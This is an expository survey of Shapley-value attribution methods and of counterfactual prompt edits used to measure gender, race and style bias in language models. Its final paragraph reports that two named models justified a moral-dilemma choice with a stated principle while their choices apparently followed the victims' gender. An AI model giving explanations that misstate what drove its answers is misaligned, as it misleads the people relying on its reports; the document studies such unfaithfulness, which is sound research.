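The gene experiment used real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and a drug response simulated from 40 of them. The model was a Lasso, a linear model that tends to choose a few genes from each correlated group and ignore the rest. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional values did, because they gave credit to correlated genes that the Lasso had ignored. Interventional values improved with an Elastic Net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated genes. Someone who wants to learn about the data can therefore also change the model and keep the simpler interventional expectation.

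Rozenfeld rejects this division by purpose. He shows that with two features, conditional Shapley values are the average of the values under two causal assumptions, one that x₁ causes x₂ and one that x₂ causes x₁. In the small example, x₁ gets all 0.5 under the first assumption and x₂ gets it all under the second, so each gets 0.25 on average. The two assumptions can't both be true, and if the features only share a cause, neither is. In his view, the conditional approach therefore treats correlation as causation, whereas the interventional approach's faults are practical and come from sparse data and poor extrapolation.

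The mathematics is right, but the criticism applies only to people who read the scores causally. Reading the 0.25 as "learning x₂ would have improved our guess of the output" involves no causal mistake. Calling the other fault practical understates it, because more data would never have included (1, 0) and so couldn't have corrected the output of 3.

### Attempts to have it both ways

Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, multiply the model's output by the probability of the input. If x′ is a baseline, their value function is

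v(S) = f(x_S, x′_R) × p(x_S, x′_R)

An impossible input has p = 0, so the model's output for it can't affect the result. The value function is provably the only one that satisfies a list of axioms, including one that limits the effect of changing the model where data is rare. The method, Joint Baseline Shapley, needs a baseline and an estimate of p. The estimate comes from a classifier trained to tell real inputs from artificial ones.

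Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) object in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* that the resulting scores explain f × p rather than f. Their example has two independent standard normal features and the model f = exp(x₁²/2). The density p contains the factor exp(−x₁²/2), which cancels f, so f × p depends only on x₂. A version of the method that averages over baselines then gives x₁ a score of zero, although x₁ is the only feature the model uses.

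Experiments by Yeh and colleagues seem to support this. They removed the highest-scoring pixels from photographs and measured the area under the resulting curve, where lower is better. For f × p, their method scored 0.207 and ordinary Shapley values with a fixed baseline scored 0.27. For f alone, their method did worse than the ordinary values, scoring 0.549 to their 0.504.

Taufiq and colleagues propose ManifoldShap instead. It starts with interventional draws, discards those outside a region Z of realistic inputs, and averages the model's outputs for the rest:

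v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S), X in Z ]

This requires a classifier to identify realistic inputs, and some of the draws must land in Z for every set S. Taufiq and colleagues acknowledge that a small Z protects the explanation from strange inputs but makes it a less accurate account of what causes the output, while a large Z gives nearly the same values as the interventional expectation.

The test used two features with a correlation of 0.85 and an output that depended only on the first. In an altered version, the second feature also mattered, but only outside a region that contains 99.9% of the data. The table shows how often each method wrongly ranked the second feature above the first in the original version, and how often it still did so after the change.

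| Method | Original function (%) | Altered function (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interventional | 0 | More than 50 |
| ManifoldShap | 4 | About 10 |
| Conditional | More than 30 | More than 10 |

ManifoldShap does well here because the features, though correlated, still differ in many realistic inputs. When the features are always equal, as in the small example, Z contains only (0, 0) and (1, 1). Keeping x₂ = 1 then forces x₁ to be 1, and ManifoldShap gives 0.25 to each feature, as the conditional expectation does.

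Suppose instead that the features differ in 10% of inputs. ManifoldShap gives f's unused feature a score of 0 if Z includes those inputs and 0.25 if Z excludes them. The conditional value is 0.2 in either case. So the quality of ManifoldShap's scores depends on which inputs the user chooses to include in Z.

### Adding causes from the real world

A different response is to ask what would happen if someone changed the feature in the real world. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) also defines the value function as an average under the do-operator, but allows features to affect each other. If season affects temperature, setting the season also changes the distribution of temperatures.

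Heskes and colleagues use the example of a model that predicts bicycle rentals from temperature and ignores the season. It is 13 degrees on one autumn day and one winter day. To use invented numbers, suppose that, compared with the yearly average, 13 degrees lowers the prediction by 40 rentals, typical winter temperatures lower it by 200, and typical autumn temperatures raise it by 20.

| Day | Method | Score of season | Score of temperature |
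| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autumn | Interventional | 0 | −40 |
| Autumn | Causal | +10 | −50 |
| Winter | Interventional | 0 | −40 |
| Winter | Causal | −100 | +60 |

The interventional explanations, which contain only direct effects, are identical. The causal ones reflect that 13 degrees is cool for autumn and mild for winter, which Heskes and colleagues think is closer to how people explain things. They include the indirect effect of season through temperature, and Heskes and colleagues' method can report direct and indirect effects separately.

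This approach requires a causal graph, which shows which features affect which. A partial graph is enough for the procedure Heskes and colleagues recommend, but the data can't determine the missing arrows, and those arrows affect the explanation. The next table again uses the two models with equal binary features and the input (1, 1).

| Method | Scores for f | Scores for g |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interventional | 0.5 and 0 | 1.0 and −0.5 |
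| Conditional | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| Joint Baseline, with baseline (0, 0) | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| ManifoldShap, real inputs only | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| Causal, if x₁ causes x₂ | 0.5 and 0 | 0.5 and 0 |
| Causal, if x₂ causes x₁ | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.75 and −0.25 |
| Causal, if both have a common cause | 0.5 and 0 | 1.0 and −0.5 |

Only one row assigns zero to the unused feature without using the output for (1, 0), and that row requires knowing that x₁ causes x₂. The last row matches the first because setting a feature by hand does not change another feature that only shares a cause with it.

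*RelShap* (2026) gets a similar result using known rules instead of causes. If a postcode determines the city, keeping the postcode also fixes the city. When only the city is kept, the postcode is drawn at random. This avoids many impossible inputs, but only those that break a rule someone has written down.

### From columns to words

To apply the small example to text, suppose that half the items in a news collection mention Hong Kong, and that "Hong" and "Kong" always occur together. A classifier that outputs 1 whenever it finds "Hong" is then the model f. Conditional Shapley values divide the credit equally between the two words, while interventional values give it all to "Hong". But computing the interventional values means running the classifier on phrases like "Hong weather". If its outputs on these phrases are strange, the classifier resembles g.

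Most neighbouring words don't depend on each other this strongly, but a sentence has many weaker dependencies, and random draws break nearly all of them. Suppose we keep "not" and "film" from "not a bad film" and take the two middle words from another review, "the plot drags badly". The classifier then receives "not plot drags film". Drawing each word from a different review, as the joint-marginal variant would, makes coherent text even less likely.

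Another problem is that the third word of one review has no particular connection with the third word of another, whereas a table's age column means the same thing in every row. The "usual distribution" of an absent word is therefore little more than a list of common words. We can still enter "not plot drags film" into the program, so the argument about setting inputs by hand holds, but it is less clear why anyone would want to compare the review with that text.

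People who compute Shapley values for text usually replace absent words with a fixed token instead of random draws. *Contrastive Learning-based Sentence Encoders Implicitly Weight Informative Words* (2023) notes that they often use an uninformative token such as the mask token, and *TextGenSHAP* (2023) uses the padding token. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* treats a fixed replacement as a limiting case of the interventional expectation, with only one possible draw. These explanations are therefore interventional, often implicitly, and their scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the original text and its output on a row of special tokens, instead of its average output across texts.

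*SyntaxShap* (2024) reports very little difference in its faithfulness results between changing attention weights and replacing tokens with random ones. Neither method takes the remaining words into account, so the comparison doesn't show whether a replacement should depend on them.

### Can a language model supply the conditional distribution?

Conditional values require a second model, which for text is a language model. Input marginalization already uses one, and it amounts to the conditional expectation with a single word missing, which is why it gives predictable words low scores. Shapley values reduce this effect because they also include sets that lack the context that makes a word predictable. In the news example, removing "Hong" alone changes nothing, since the language model can predict it from "Kong", but the Shapley value of "Hong" is still 0.25.

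Shapley values also make the language model's task harder, because many of the sets keep only a few words. *Faithful and Robust Local Interpretability for Textual Predictions* (2023) observes that sentences with generated replacements are often still meaningless. It also cites a comparison of two versions of Anchors, a method that looks for a few words that are enough to secure a prediction. The version that replaced words using BERT was ten times slower than the one that used mask tokens, even on short texts, and its explanations were not significantly better.

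*Asymmetric feature interaction for interpreting model predictions* (2023) argues that replacements drawn to fit the remaining words, though fluent, can still produce text outside the classifier's domain, just as random draws do. It proposes training the language model on the classifier's own training data, so that the replacements resemble texts the classifier has learned from. This should help when there is a lot of such data. With a few thousand reviews, the language model may not learn enough to write convincing reviews.

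The compromise methods would probably work poorly on text. ManifoldShap would have to discard nearly every random combination of words. If one in 100,000 reads like natural text, it would need about 100,000 draws for each usable one. Drawing the words from a language model would solve that, but the result would be close to the conditional expectation. Joint Baseline Shapley multiplies the classifier's output by the probability of the text. One odd word can make a sentence thousands of times less probable, while the classifier's output only varies between 0 and 1, so the scores would mostly show which words make the text likely.

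Causal Shapley values require a causal graph of the words. When a person writes a review, their opinion of the film presumably leads them to choose both "superb" and "loved", so the two words have a common cause. Changing one by hand doesn't change the other, so the calculation reduces to the interventional expectation. But in text from an autoregressive model, each token influences the later ones, so setting an early word by hand would mean regenerating everything after it.

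Treating words that belong together as a single feature sometimes avoids the dispute. *SyntaxShap* criticises methods that remove tokens independently for overlooking how strongly the tokens in a sentence are correlated, and uses the sentence's grammatical structure instead. If "Hong Kong" is one feature in the news example, its score is 0.5 with either expectation and for either model, because no draw can separate the two words. But the explanation then no longer shows which of the two words the classifier was using.

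## What causal question does an edited prompt answer?

Janzing and colleagues argued that anyone can set a program's inputs by hand, however those inputs are related in the real world. With a language model, this means changing a word and running the model again. Such an edit is a real experiment, and its result is a fact about the model. But it can be hard to say what caused the result, especially when the edit was meant to change an attribute such as a patient's gender.

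### An edit is an experiment on the model

Medical trials need groups of patients because nobody can both give a patient a drug and withhold it at the same moment. But we can run the same language model on both "not a bad film" and "not a good film". If the software adds no randomness, only the text differs between the runs, so the difference between the outputs is the effect of giving the model one text instead of the other.

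Comparing texts that people happened to write is much weaker evidence. Feder, Oved and colleagues (2020), in *CausaLM*, use the example of a classifier that predicts the sentiment of political news. Writers choose their adjectives partly according to which politician they are writing about, so articles with positive adjectives also differ from other articles in whom they discuss. Suppose the classifier ignores adjectives and outputs 0.8 for any article about politician A and 0.3 for any article about politician B. If 90% of the articles with positive adjectives are about A, but only 20% of the others are, the average outputs are 0.75 and 0.40. The adjectives seem to matter a lot, although deleting them would change nothing. If C stands for the presence of positive adjectives, then in the notation of Pearl's do-operator

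E[ f(X) | C = 1 ] ≠ E[ f(X) | do(C = 1) ]

The left side is the average output for articles that already contain such adjectives, and the right side is the average output after someone adds them and changes nothing else.

A problem like the one with patients remains, however. As *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) points out, we can run a network on any text, but we never observe the text that the author would have written if one thing had been different. This hardly matters for the effect of one word, because we can write the other text ourselves, but it matters a great deal for the effect of the politician, since an article about B would probably also have different adjectives, topics and quotations.

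### Four questions about the name "Dave"

*Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates Captum, Meta's open-source library of explanation methods, on the prompt "Dave lives in Palm Coast, FL and is a lawyer. His personal interests include". The user marks the name, city, state, occupation and pronoun as features and supplies a replacement for each, here "Sarah", "Seattle", "WA", "doctor" and "Her". Captum then measures how the replacements change the log-probability of a continuation such as "playing golf, hiking, and cooking."

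We could ask at least four questions about "Dave". All the numbers in this table are invented, and the model's probability of mentioning golf is 0.30 for the original prompt.

| Question | What replaces "Dave" | New output | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What happens if a symbol for a missing word replaces the name? | An unknown token | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| What difference does "Dave" make compared with "Sarah"? | "Sarah" | 0.18 | 0.12 |
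| What difference does "Dave" make compared with a typical name? | Many common names in turn, with the outputs averaged | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| What difference does the person's gender make? | Some description of the same person as a woman | Depends on the description | Unclear |

The effect of replacing a word with the missing-word symbol includes the model's reaction to the symbol itself, and Miglani and colleagues recommend an alternative that fits the context. Sometimes, though, leaving text out is an ordinary alternative, as with sample reviews, which people include in some prompts and omit from others. In another of their examples, a prompt contains four labeled sample reviews before the review that the model has to classify, and the baseline is a prompt with no samples. All four samples lowered the model's confidence in the answer "Positive". The largest drop came from a positive sample,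 "I loved it, it was an amazing story!"

Replacing "Dave" with "Sarah" gives a precise answer about those two names, which might not hold for "Mike" or "Priya". The typical alternative is less arbitrary, but someone has to choose the distribution of names, and the first names of Florida lawyers aren't the first names of American toddlers. (Whether the names should fit the rest of the prompt is the dispute over interventional and conditional expectations again.)

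Captum can draw alternatives from a distribution of common first names, and Miglani and colleagues use this option to compute Shapley values for the original prompt.

| Feature | Golfing | Hiking | Cooking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Dave" | 0.47 | −0.26 | −0.45 |
| "His" | 0.22 | −0.07 | −0.26 |

"Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models" reports that the male name and pronoun make golf more likely and cooking less likely, and calls such associations potentially biased. This is a reasonable suspicion, but the scores compare "Dave" with other names, which can differ in the age, nationality and informality they suggest as well as in gender. Changing the name and pronoun separately can also produce "Sarah ... His personal interests", where "his" seems to refer to somebody else. Captum lets users avoid this by grouping the name and pronoun into one feature.

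### Why there is no single edit for gender

Suppose we want to know how a patient's gender affects a model's diagnosis. We could replace "male" with "female", swap the pronouns, change the name, or add the line "patient gender: female". Each of these edits makes the patient a woman but also changes the text in other ways, and the model may respond to those changes too.

*Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) connects this problem with work by the epidemiologists Tyler VanderWeele and Miguel Hernán on treatments that come in several versions. People can lose ten kilograms through exercise, surgery or illness, so losing ten kilograms has no single effect on life expectancy. The question of a treatment's effect has a definite answer only if all the versions have the same effect, an assumption that VanderWeele calls treatment variation irrelevance. Otherwise the treatment combines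 the change of interest with the way it came about.

According to Yang and colleagues, every edit that changes an attribute is a compound treatment of this kind, because a text can't convey a gender without using some particular words. The edit is well defined, since we know exactly which tokens changed, but it doesn't define "the effect of gender".

VanderWeele and Hernán's work suggests several ways to deal with this. We can narrow the question until it allows only one version, such as the effect of replacing "he" with "she". We can try many wordings and show that they have about the same effect. Or we can estimate an average effect over wordings, if we can state the conditions under which that average is meaningful. Yang and colleagues follow a version of the last approach, measuring how much the output changes when an edit of the same size doesn't change the patient's gender.

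### The paraphrase control

Their first experiment used MedQA, a collection of multiple-choice medical exam questions about patients. They removed the questions in which gender is clinically relevant and those that weren't about diagnosis, which left 919. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of the questions when they swapped all the gender words, and to 14.1% when they left the gender words alone and paraphrased one randomly chosen sentence. So the 14.9% figure alone is not good evidence of serious gender bias.

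The 0.8-point difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.27). For a 70-billion-parameter version, the rates were 7.4% after a gender swap and 6.0% after a paraphrase, a significant difference (p = 0.038). The experiment therefore shows that the raw rates greatly exaggerate the effect of gender, but it doesn't rule out an effect.

The paraphrase has to change about as much text as the gender swap does. Yang and colleagues count the tokens that an edit inserts, deletes or replaces and divide by the number of tokens in the original. They then ask GPT-5.2 for a rewording that changes the same percentage, measure the result and ask again if it is off by more than half a percentage point. If 50 attempts aren't enough, they use the closest one that doesn't exceed the target. In one case, a 28-year-old woman asks why her arms sometimes hurt when she sneezes. The gender swap changes one of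 the prompt's 58 tokens, and so does the paraphrase, which turns "a somewhat intense ache" into "a fairly intense ache".

One experiment tested whether a paraphrase needs to change as many tokens as the edit it is compared with. It gave Llama-3.1-8B paraphrases of 100 medical cases, with between 5% and 60% of the tokens changed. As more tokens changed, the share of answers that changed rose from 6% to 14% on whether the patient could manage at home, and from 5% to 13% on whether the patient should visit a clinic. A gender swap that changes 3% of the tokens would therefore seem to have no effect when compared with a paraphrase that changes 40%, even if the swap had an effect of its own.

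Matching the length doesn't guarantee the same meaning. "Fairly intense" is arguably a bit worse than "somewhat intense", and a doctor might take it that way. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that such shifts make the control stricter than it should be, because the output then changes partly for good medical reasons.

### Measuring the change

The share of changed answers, or flip rate, is easy to understand but misses a lot. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, the answer is still "yes" and the flip rate counts no change. Yang and colleagues therefore also compare the probabilities directly. If P and Q are the model's probabilities for the possible answers before and after an edit, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is

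KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(k) log( P(k) / Q(k) )

where the sum runs over the answers k. This has the same form as the distortion D that Sridhar and colleagues measured, and it has no upper limit. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) compares each distribution with their average M:

JSD = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

With base-2 logarithms, the JSD lies between 0 and 1, and the fall from 0.95 to 0.85 gives a value of about 0.02. Mutual information and the phi coefficient measure how closely the answers before and after the edit agree across the whole dataset. Like the flip rate, they use only the final answers.

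For each case i, the main test computes

Δᵢ = JSD(original, gender swap) − JSD(original, paraphrase)

and asks, with a paired t-test, whether the average of Δᵢ is greater than zero. The measures based on final answers give only one number per dataset, so Yang and colleagues resample the cases 1,000 times and count how often the gender swap fails to come out ahead. They keep each case's gender swap and paraphrase together in every resample.

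In simulations with effects of known size, the two divergences detected moderate effects that the other measures nearly always missed. The difference was largest for a question the model answered "yes" in 99 of 100 cases, where mutual information and phi detected no effect of any size.

### Do the published effects survive the control?

Other researchers had used MedPerturb, a dataset of 100 clinical cases, to argue that gender and writing style influence language models more than they influence human experts. Yang and colleagues repeated that analysis with Llama-3.1 models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. The models answered three yes-or-no questions about whether each patient could manage at home, should visit a clinic, and needed resources such as laboratory tests. The four kinds of edit swapped the gender words, removed them, added expressions of uncertainty such as "maybe", or added colourful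 language such as exclamations and "really".

Yang and colleagues ran 120 tests, one for each combination of four edits, three questions, five measures and two models. Because so many tests would produce some false positives, they required a p-value below 0.05/12, or about 0.004. Only five tests met that threshold, all for colourful language and the smaller model. On the question about managing at home, colourful language changed the answer 17 percentage points more often than paraphrases did. Neither gender edit had a significant effect on any question for either model.

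The results for the style edits depended heavily on the choice of control. When the control was the original text plus the sentence "A family member came with me to the appointment", colourful and uncertain language both had significant effects on the larger model too. But the style edits typically changed more than half as many tokens as the original contained, so adding one short sentence was a poor match for them. The gender edits had no significant effect against this control either.

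A test that finds so little might be too strict, so Yang and colleagues checked it with an edit that had to matter. They swapped the patient's gender and asked the models "Is this patient male?" The answer changed in 87% of cases for the smaller model and 96% for the larger one, and all five measures showed a significant effect. They also asked the same question after making the patient a year older, which shouldn't matter. For the smaller model, four of the five measures showed no significant effect, and the fifth was borderline (p = 0.046). These checks show that the method detects a huge effect and mostly finds none when the edit is trivial. They give little evidence about whether it would detect a gender effect of realistic size, which would lie between the two.

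### Equal size can hide a consistent direction

In all the tests so far, Yang and colleagues compared how much the output moved, regardless of direction. But changing an attribute can consistently move the output in one direction without moving it any further than a paraphrase does. Here are some invented shifts in the log-odds of a favourable decision, log(p / (1 − p)), for four applicants.

| Applicant | After changing the applicant's race | After paraphrasing |
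| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +1.0 | +1.2 |
| 2 | +0.9 | −0.8 |
| 3 | +1.1 | +0.9 |
| 4 | +1.0 | −1.1 |
| Average size, ignoring the sign | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Average shift | +1.0 | +0.05 |

The change of race and the paraphrases shift the prediction by equal amounts, so a test that compares only the sizes of the shifts would find no difference. But the change of race always helps the applicant, while the paraphrases help about as often as they hurt.

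Yang and colleagues tested for a direction with Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies. They asked two Qwen3 models whether each person was a professor or a nurse, and measured the log-odds of "professor". They swapped the gender words in 4,472 biographies, half of them originally about men and half about women, and fitted

Δᵢ = β dᵢ + error

Here Δᵢ is the log-odds after the swap minus the log-odds after a paraphrase, and dᵢ is +1 if the swap made the person a woman and −1 if it made the person a man. The estimate of β was −0.49 for the 32-billion-parameter model and −0.52 for the 8-billion-parameter one, both with p-values far below 10⁻²⁰. Making the person a woman multiplied the odds of "professor" by about 0.6.

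Swapping in both directions deals with much of the wording problem. If merely editing a biography made "professor" slightly less likely, this would lower Δᵢ equally for swaps to a woman and swaps to a man, and the two effects would cancel out in β. The estimate still describes only the effect of the gender words in these biographies, so it could differ if a first name were the only sign of gender.

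The flip rate barely reflects this bias. For the larger model, the gender swap changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than the paraphrases did. The models usually predicted the profession with high confidence, and their log-odds varied by 15 to 20 between biographies, so a shift of half a unit rarely changed the answer. The same shift would matter more in decisions where the model was less confident.

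### What a null result leaves open

The clearest case for caution comes from DiscrimEval, a set of imagined decisions about people, such as whether to approve an application. Its creators had reported signs of discrimination in Claude 2.0. Yang and colleagues used 70 of its scenarios with the Llama models and compared a white 60-year-old man with 14 other profiles that differed in gender, race or age. None of the 14 contrasts was significant against the paraphrase control for either model.

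Yet some of the raw effects were large. For the 70-billion-parameter model, making the person Black raised the log-odds of "yes" by an average of 1.00, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Making the person 100 years old lowered the log-odds by 0.72. These are averages of signed shifts, so they show a tendency in one direction, but the tests compared only the size of the changes. Yang and colleagues explain that their regression is less suited to this dataset because each contrast compares one profile with a single reference, in one direction only. But one could subtract the signed shift after a paraphrase from the signed shift after the change of race, and test whether the average difference is zero. Without that test, the result of 0 out of 14 is weak evidence that these models treat the groups equally.

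Paraphrasing can also shift predictions in a consistent direction, so the direction of an effect needs a control as much as its size does. Yang and colleagues repeated Q-Pain, a study in which GPT-2 Large decides whether to give pain medication to patients of different races and genders. Five of the 28 comparisons between groups were significant, but paraphrasing also shifted the probability of refusing treatment in all 28, at the 0.05 level in a test that takes direction into account. In a separate analysis, changing a patient's race from white to Asian lowered the log-odds of treatment by 0.087 relative to adding an irrelevant sentence (p < 0.001), but by only 0.004 relative to a paraphrase (p = 0.43).

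Small samples may also hide a real effect. With 100 cases in MedPerturb, an edit that changed two or three more answers than the paraphrases did would look like chance. Even with 919 questions, the p-value of 0.27 implies a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so the data are compatible with a gender swap adding about 3 points to the smaller model's flip rate. Yang and colleagues recommend reading their null results as a failure to distinguish the effect from that of paraphrasing, which doesn't necessarily mean there is no effect.

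### When the output is random

Chatbots usually choose each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can give different answers. Suppose a model answers "yes" rather than "no" with probability 0.60 before an edit and 0.55 after it. If we sample one answer to each prompt, the two will differ 49% of the time. Two answers to the original prompt would differ 48% of the time, so the edit accounts for very little of the difference we observe.

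Comparing the probabilities themselves avoids the problem when the answer is a single token and the model's owner provides access to them. For longer answers, researchers can use the same random numbers in both runs. To choose a token, the software can add a random number g(w) to the log-probability of every possible token w and pick the one with the highest total:

next token = the w with the highest log p(w) + g(w)

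If the numbers g(w) are drawn from a Gumbel distribution, this method gives exactly the same probabilities as ordinary sampling. If both prompts use the same g(w), their answers can differ only because their probabilities differ. In the example, the two prompts would then get different yes-or-no answers only 5% of the time, which is the actual change in probability.

*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) treats a language model as a set of equations with random inputs, so that the randomness can stay fixed while something else changes. The paper uses this to work out what a model would have written if someone had changed its internals, given the text it actually wrote. The same method works for edited prompts, but it becomes less useful as an answer gets longer, because one different token changes the probabilities of every token after it.

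Holding the random numbers fixed doesn't replace the paraphrase control. Yang and colleagues sampled ten answers per prompt for MedPerturb and tested whether each edit changed the answers more than resampling did. It did in 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, but in 12 of those 14 the effect was no longer significant when compared with paraphrasing. The two tests use different statistics, and the second is more demanding, so wording may not explain all 12. For the larger model, the gender swap changed the answers more than resampling did on two of the three questions.

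Some recent studies control for neither random variation between runs nor the effect of rewording. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) tested six models on 150 MedQA questions, sampling answers with fairly high randomness. They added a phrase such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with" to the start of each question and found that 20.3% of answers changed. This figure includes changes that rerunning or rewording the original prompt would also have produced. It is also hard to reconcile with their figures for the individual models, which average 36%. Each model had the same number of comparisons, so that average should match the overall figure.

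Purkayastha and colleagues' edits sometimes contradicted the case, as when a 45-year-old white man "presents with a 25-year-old woman". They call the procedure a stress test rather than a clean causal intervention. As a stress test it's informative, because a clinical model that changes its answer so easily is unreliable whatever the reason.

### Changing a concept throughout a text

Some attributes of a text aren't tied to any particular word. Feder and colleagues note that if we delete a politician's name from an article, a classifier can probably still tell who the article is about. To remove the politician completely, we would have to rewrite most of the article, and they thought language models of the time couldn't do this reliably.

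Their method, CausaLM, changes the model instead of the text. To estimate the effect of adjectives, they continue BERT's original training with two extra tasks. One is to predict the political orientation of the politician whom the text discusses, so that BERT keeps this information. The other is to predict whether a masked word is an adjective, and here the training pushes BERT to do as badly as possible:

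L = L(original tasks) + L(orientation) − λ L(adjectives)

Each L is an error to be reduced in training, and the minus sign makes BERT lose whatever information would help it recognise adjectives. The number λ sets the strength of this effect. They then train a classifier on the altered BERT and compare its outputs with the ordinary classifier's outputs on the same texts.

This avoids awkward sentences, but it compares two different models, which is also the weakness of ROAR. Some of the difference could come from the additional training and have nothing to do with adjectives. The effect is also a sum of absolute differences in probability, so it has no direction and will rarely be exactly zero.

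For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) asked crowdworkers to edit 2,299 restaurant reviews by changing one aspect of the experience (the food, service, ambiance or noise) and leaving everything else as it was. "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" might become "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter". The resulting collection had 15,089 texts. Five other people checked each edit, and in 99% of cases the majority agreed that it had made the intended change. Five people also rated every text overall from one to five stars.

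Abraham and colleagues define the effect of changing concept C to the value c′ in a single review x as

E[ f(X) | do(C = c′, U = u) ] − f(x)

where u stands for everything else about the diner and the visit. The average runs over all the reviews that this diner might have written, so the definition allows for the many ways of saying that the lobster was terrible. In practice, they use the one version that a worker wrote.

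The star ratings let us compare an aspect's effect on a model with its effect on human readers. This table shows the average change in stars when an aspect goes from negative to positive.

| Aspect | Human ratings | BERT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues say that BERT has captured the real effects. It has captured their order, but service affects BERT's rating about 45% more than it affects people's. The workers often had to change much of the wording, and there was no paraphrase control. Still, rewording probably doesn't explain the gap, because changes with no consistent direction should mostly cancel out over hundreds of pairs.

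They also used the edited reviews to score several explanation methods, including CausaLM, on how well they predicted the change in BERT's output. The best overall was a very simple one that found a real review by another diner with the same combination of good and bad aspects as the edited text, and used BERT's output for that review. CausaLM was at a disadvantage because it can only estimate the effect of removing a concept, not of changing it from good to bad. Still, if an unrelated diner's review is a better guide than a method designed for causal explanation, the causal method isn't working very well. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* builds on this result by training a second model to imitate the first one's outputs on both the original texts and approximate counterfactuals.

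### Texts by language models and cases from real data

Language models can now do much of the rewriting that Feder and colleagues thought impractical. In *Language Models as Causal Effect Generators* (2024), the user draws a graph of which variables affect which, and a language model writes each variable's value as text, causes before effects. Changing one variable and regenerating those that depend on it gives a counterfactual version of the data. The graph makes the assumptions explicit, but the language model's tendencies can influence all the variables at once, creating links the graph doesn't show.

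Models are less dependable when they have to make a small change that produces a particular result. Purkayastha and colleagues asked each of six models for the smallest realistic change to a medical case that would make a different answer correct. Only 228 of 900 attempts were valid. One valid edit doubled a patient's weight from 50 to 100 kilograms, which doubled the correct dose of a drug. In more than half of the failures, the change was plausible but the model gave the same answer as before. Because an edit counted as valid only if it changed the model's answer, keeping only the valid edits would make almost any attribute look important, so they would be a poor sample for measuring effects.

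Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, take their cases from seven existing datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas, rather than writing new ones. They criticise earlier studies for inserting random words or letting language models edit without constraints, which can produce incoherent or medically impossible cases. They mostly pair cases that differ in at most two features, such as two patients who differ only in age and cholesterol, and turn both into text with the same template. This gave them 7,000 pairs for 18 models.

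The template keeps the wording the same except for the features, and both patients come from real data, so impossible combinations are unlikely. But if two features differ and the answer changes, the pair doesn't show which feature caused the change. Mayne and colleagues accept this because they want to know whether a model's explanation of its first answer helps an observer predict the second, and an effect that depends on two features together is useful for that purpose.

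In one moral dilemma given to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, a car will kill four men if it continues straight ahead and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that with equal numbers it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. The obvious reading is that both models preferred to save the women and that the stated principle had little effect on their choices. Each model answered each version only once, so it would be useful to check whether their choices also change when the dilemma is reworded with everyone in their original places.
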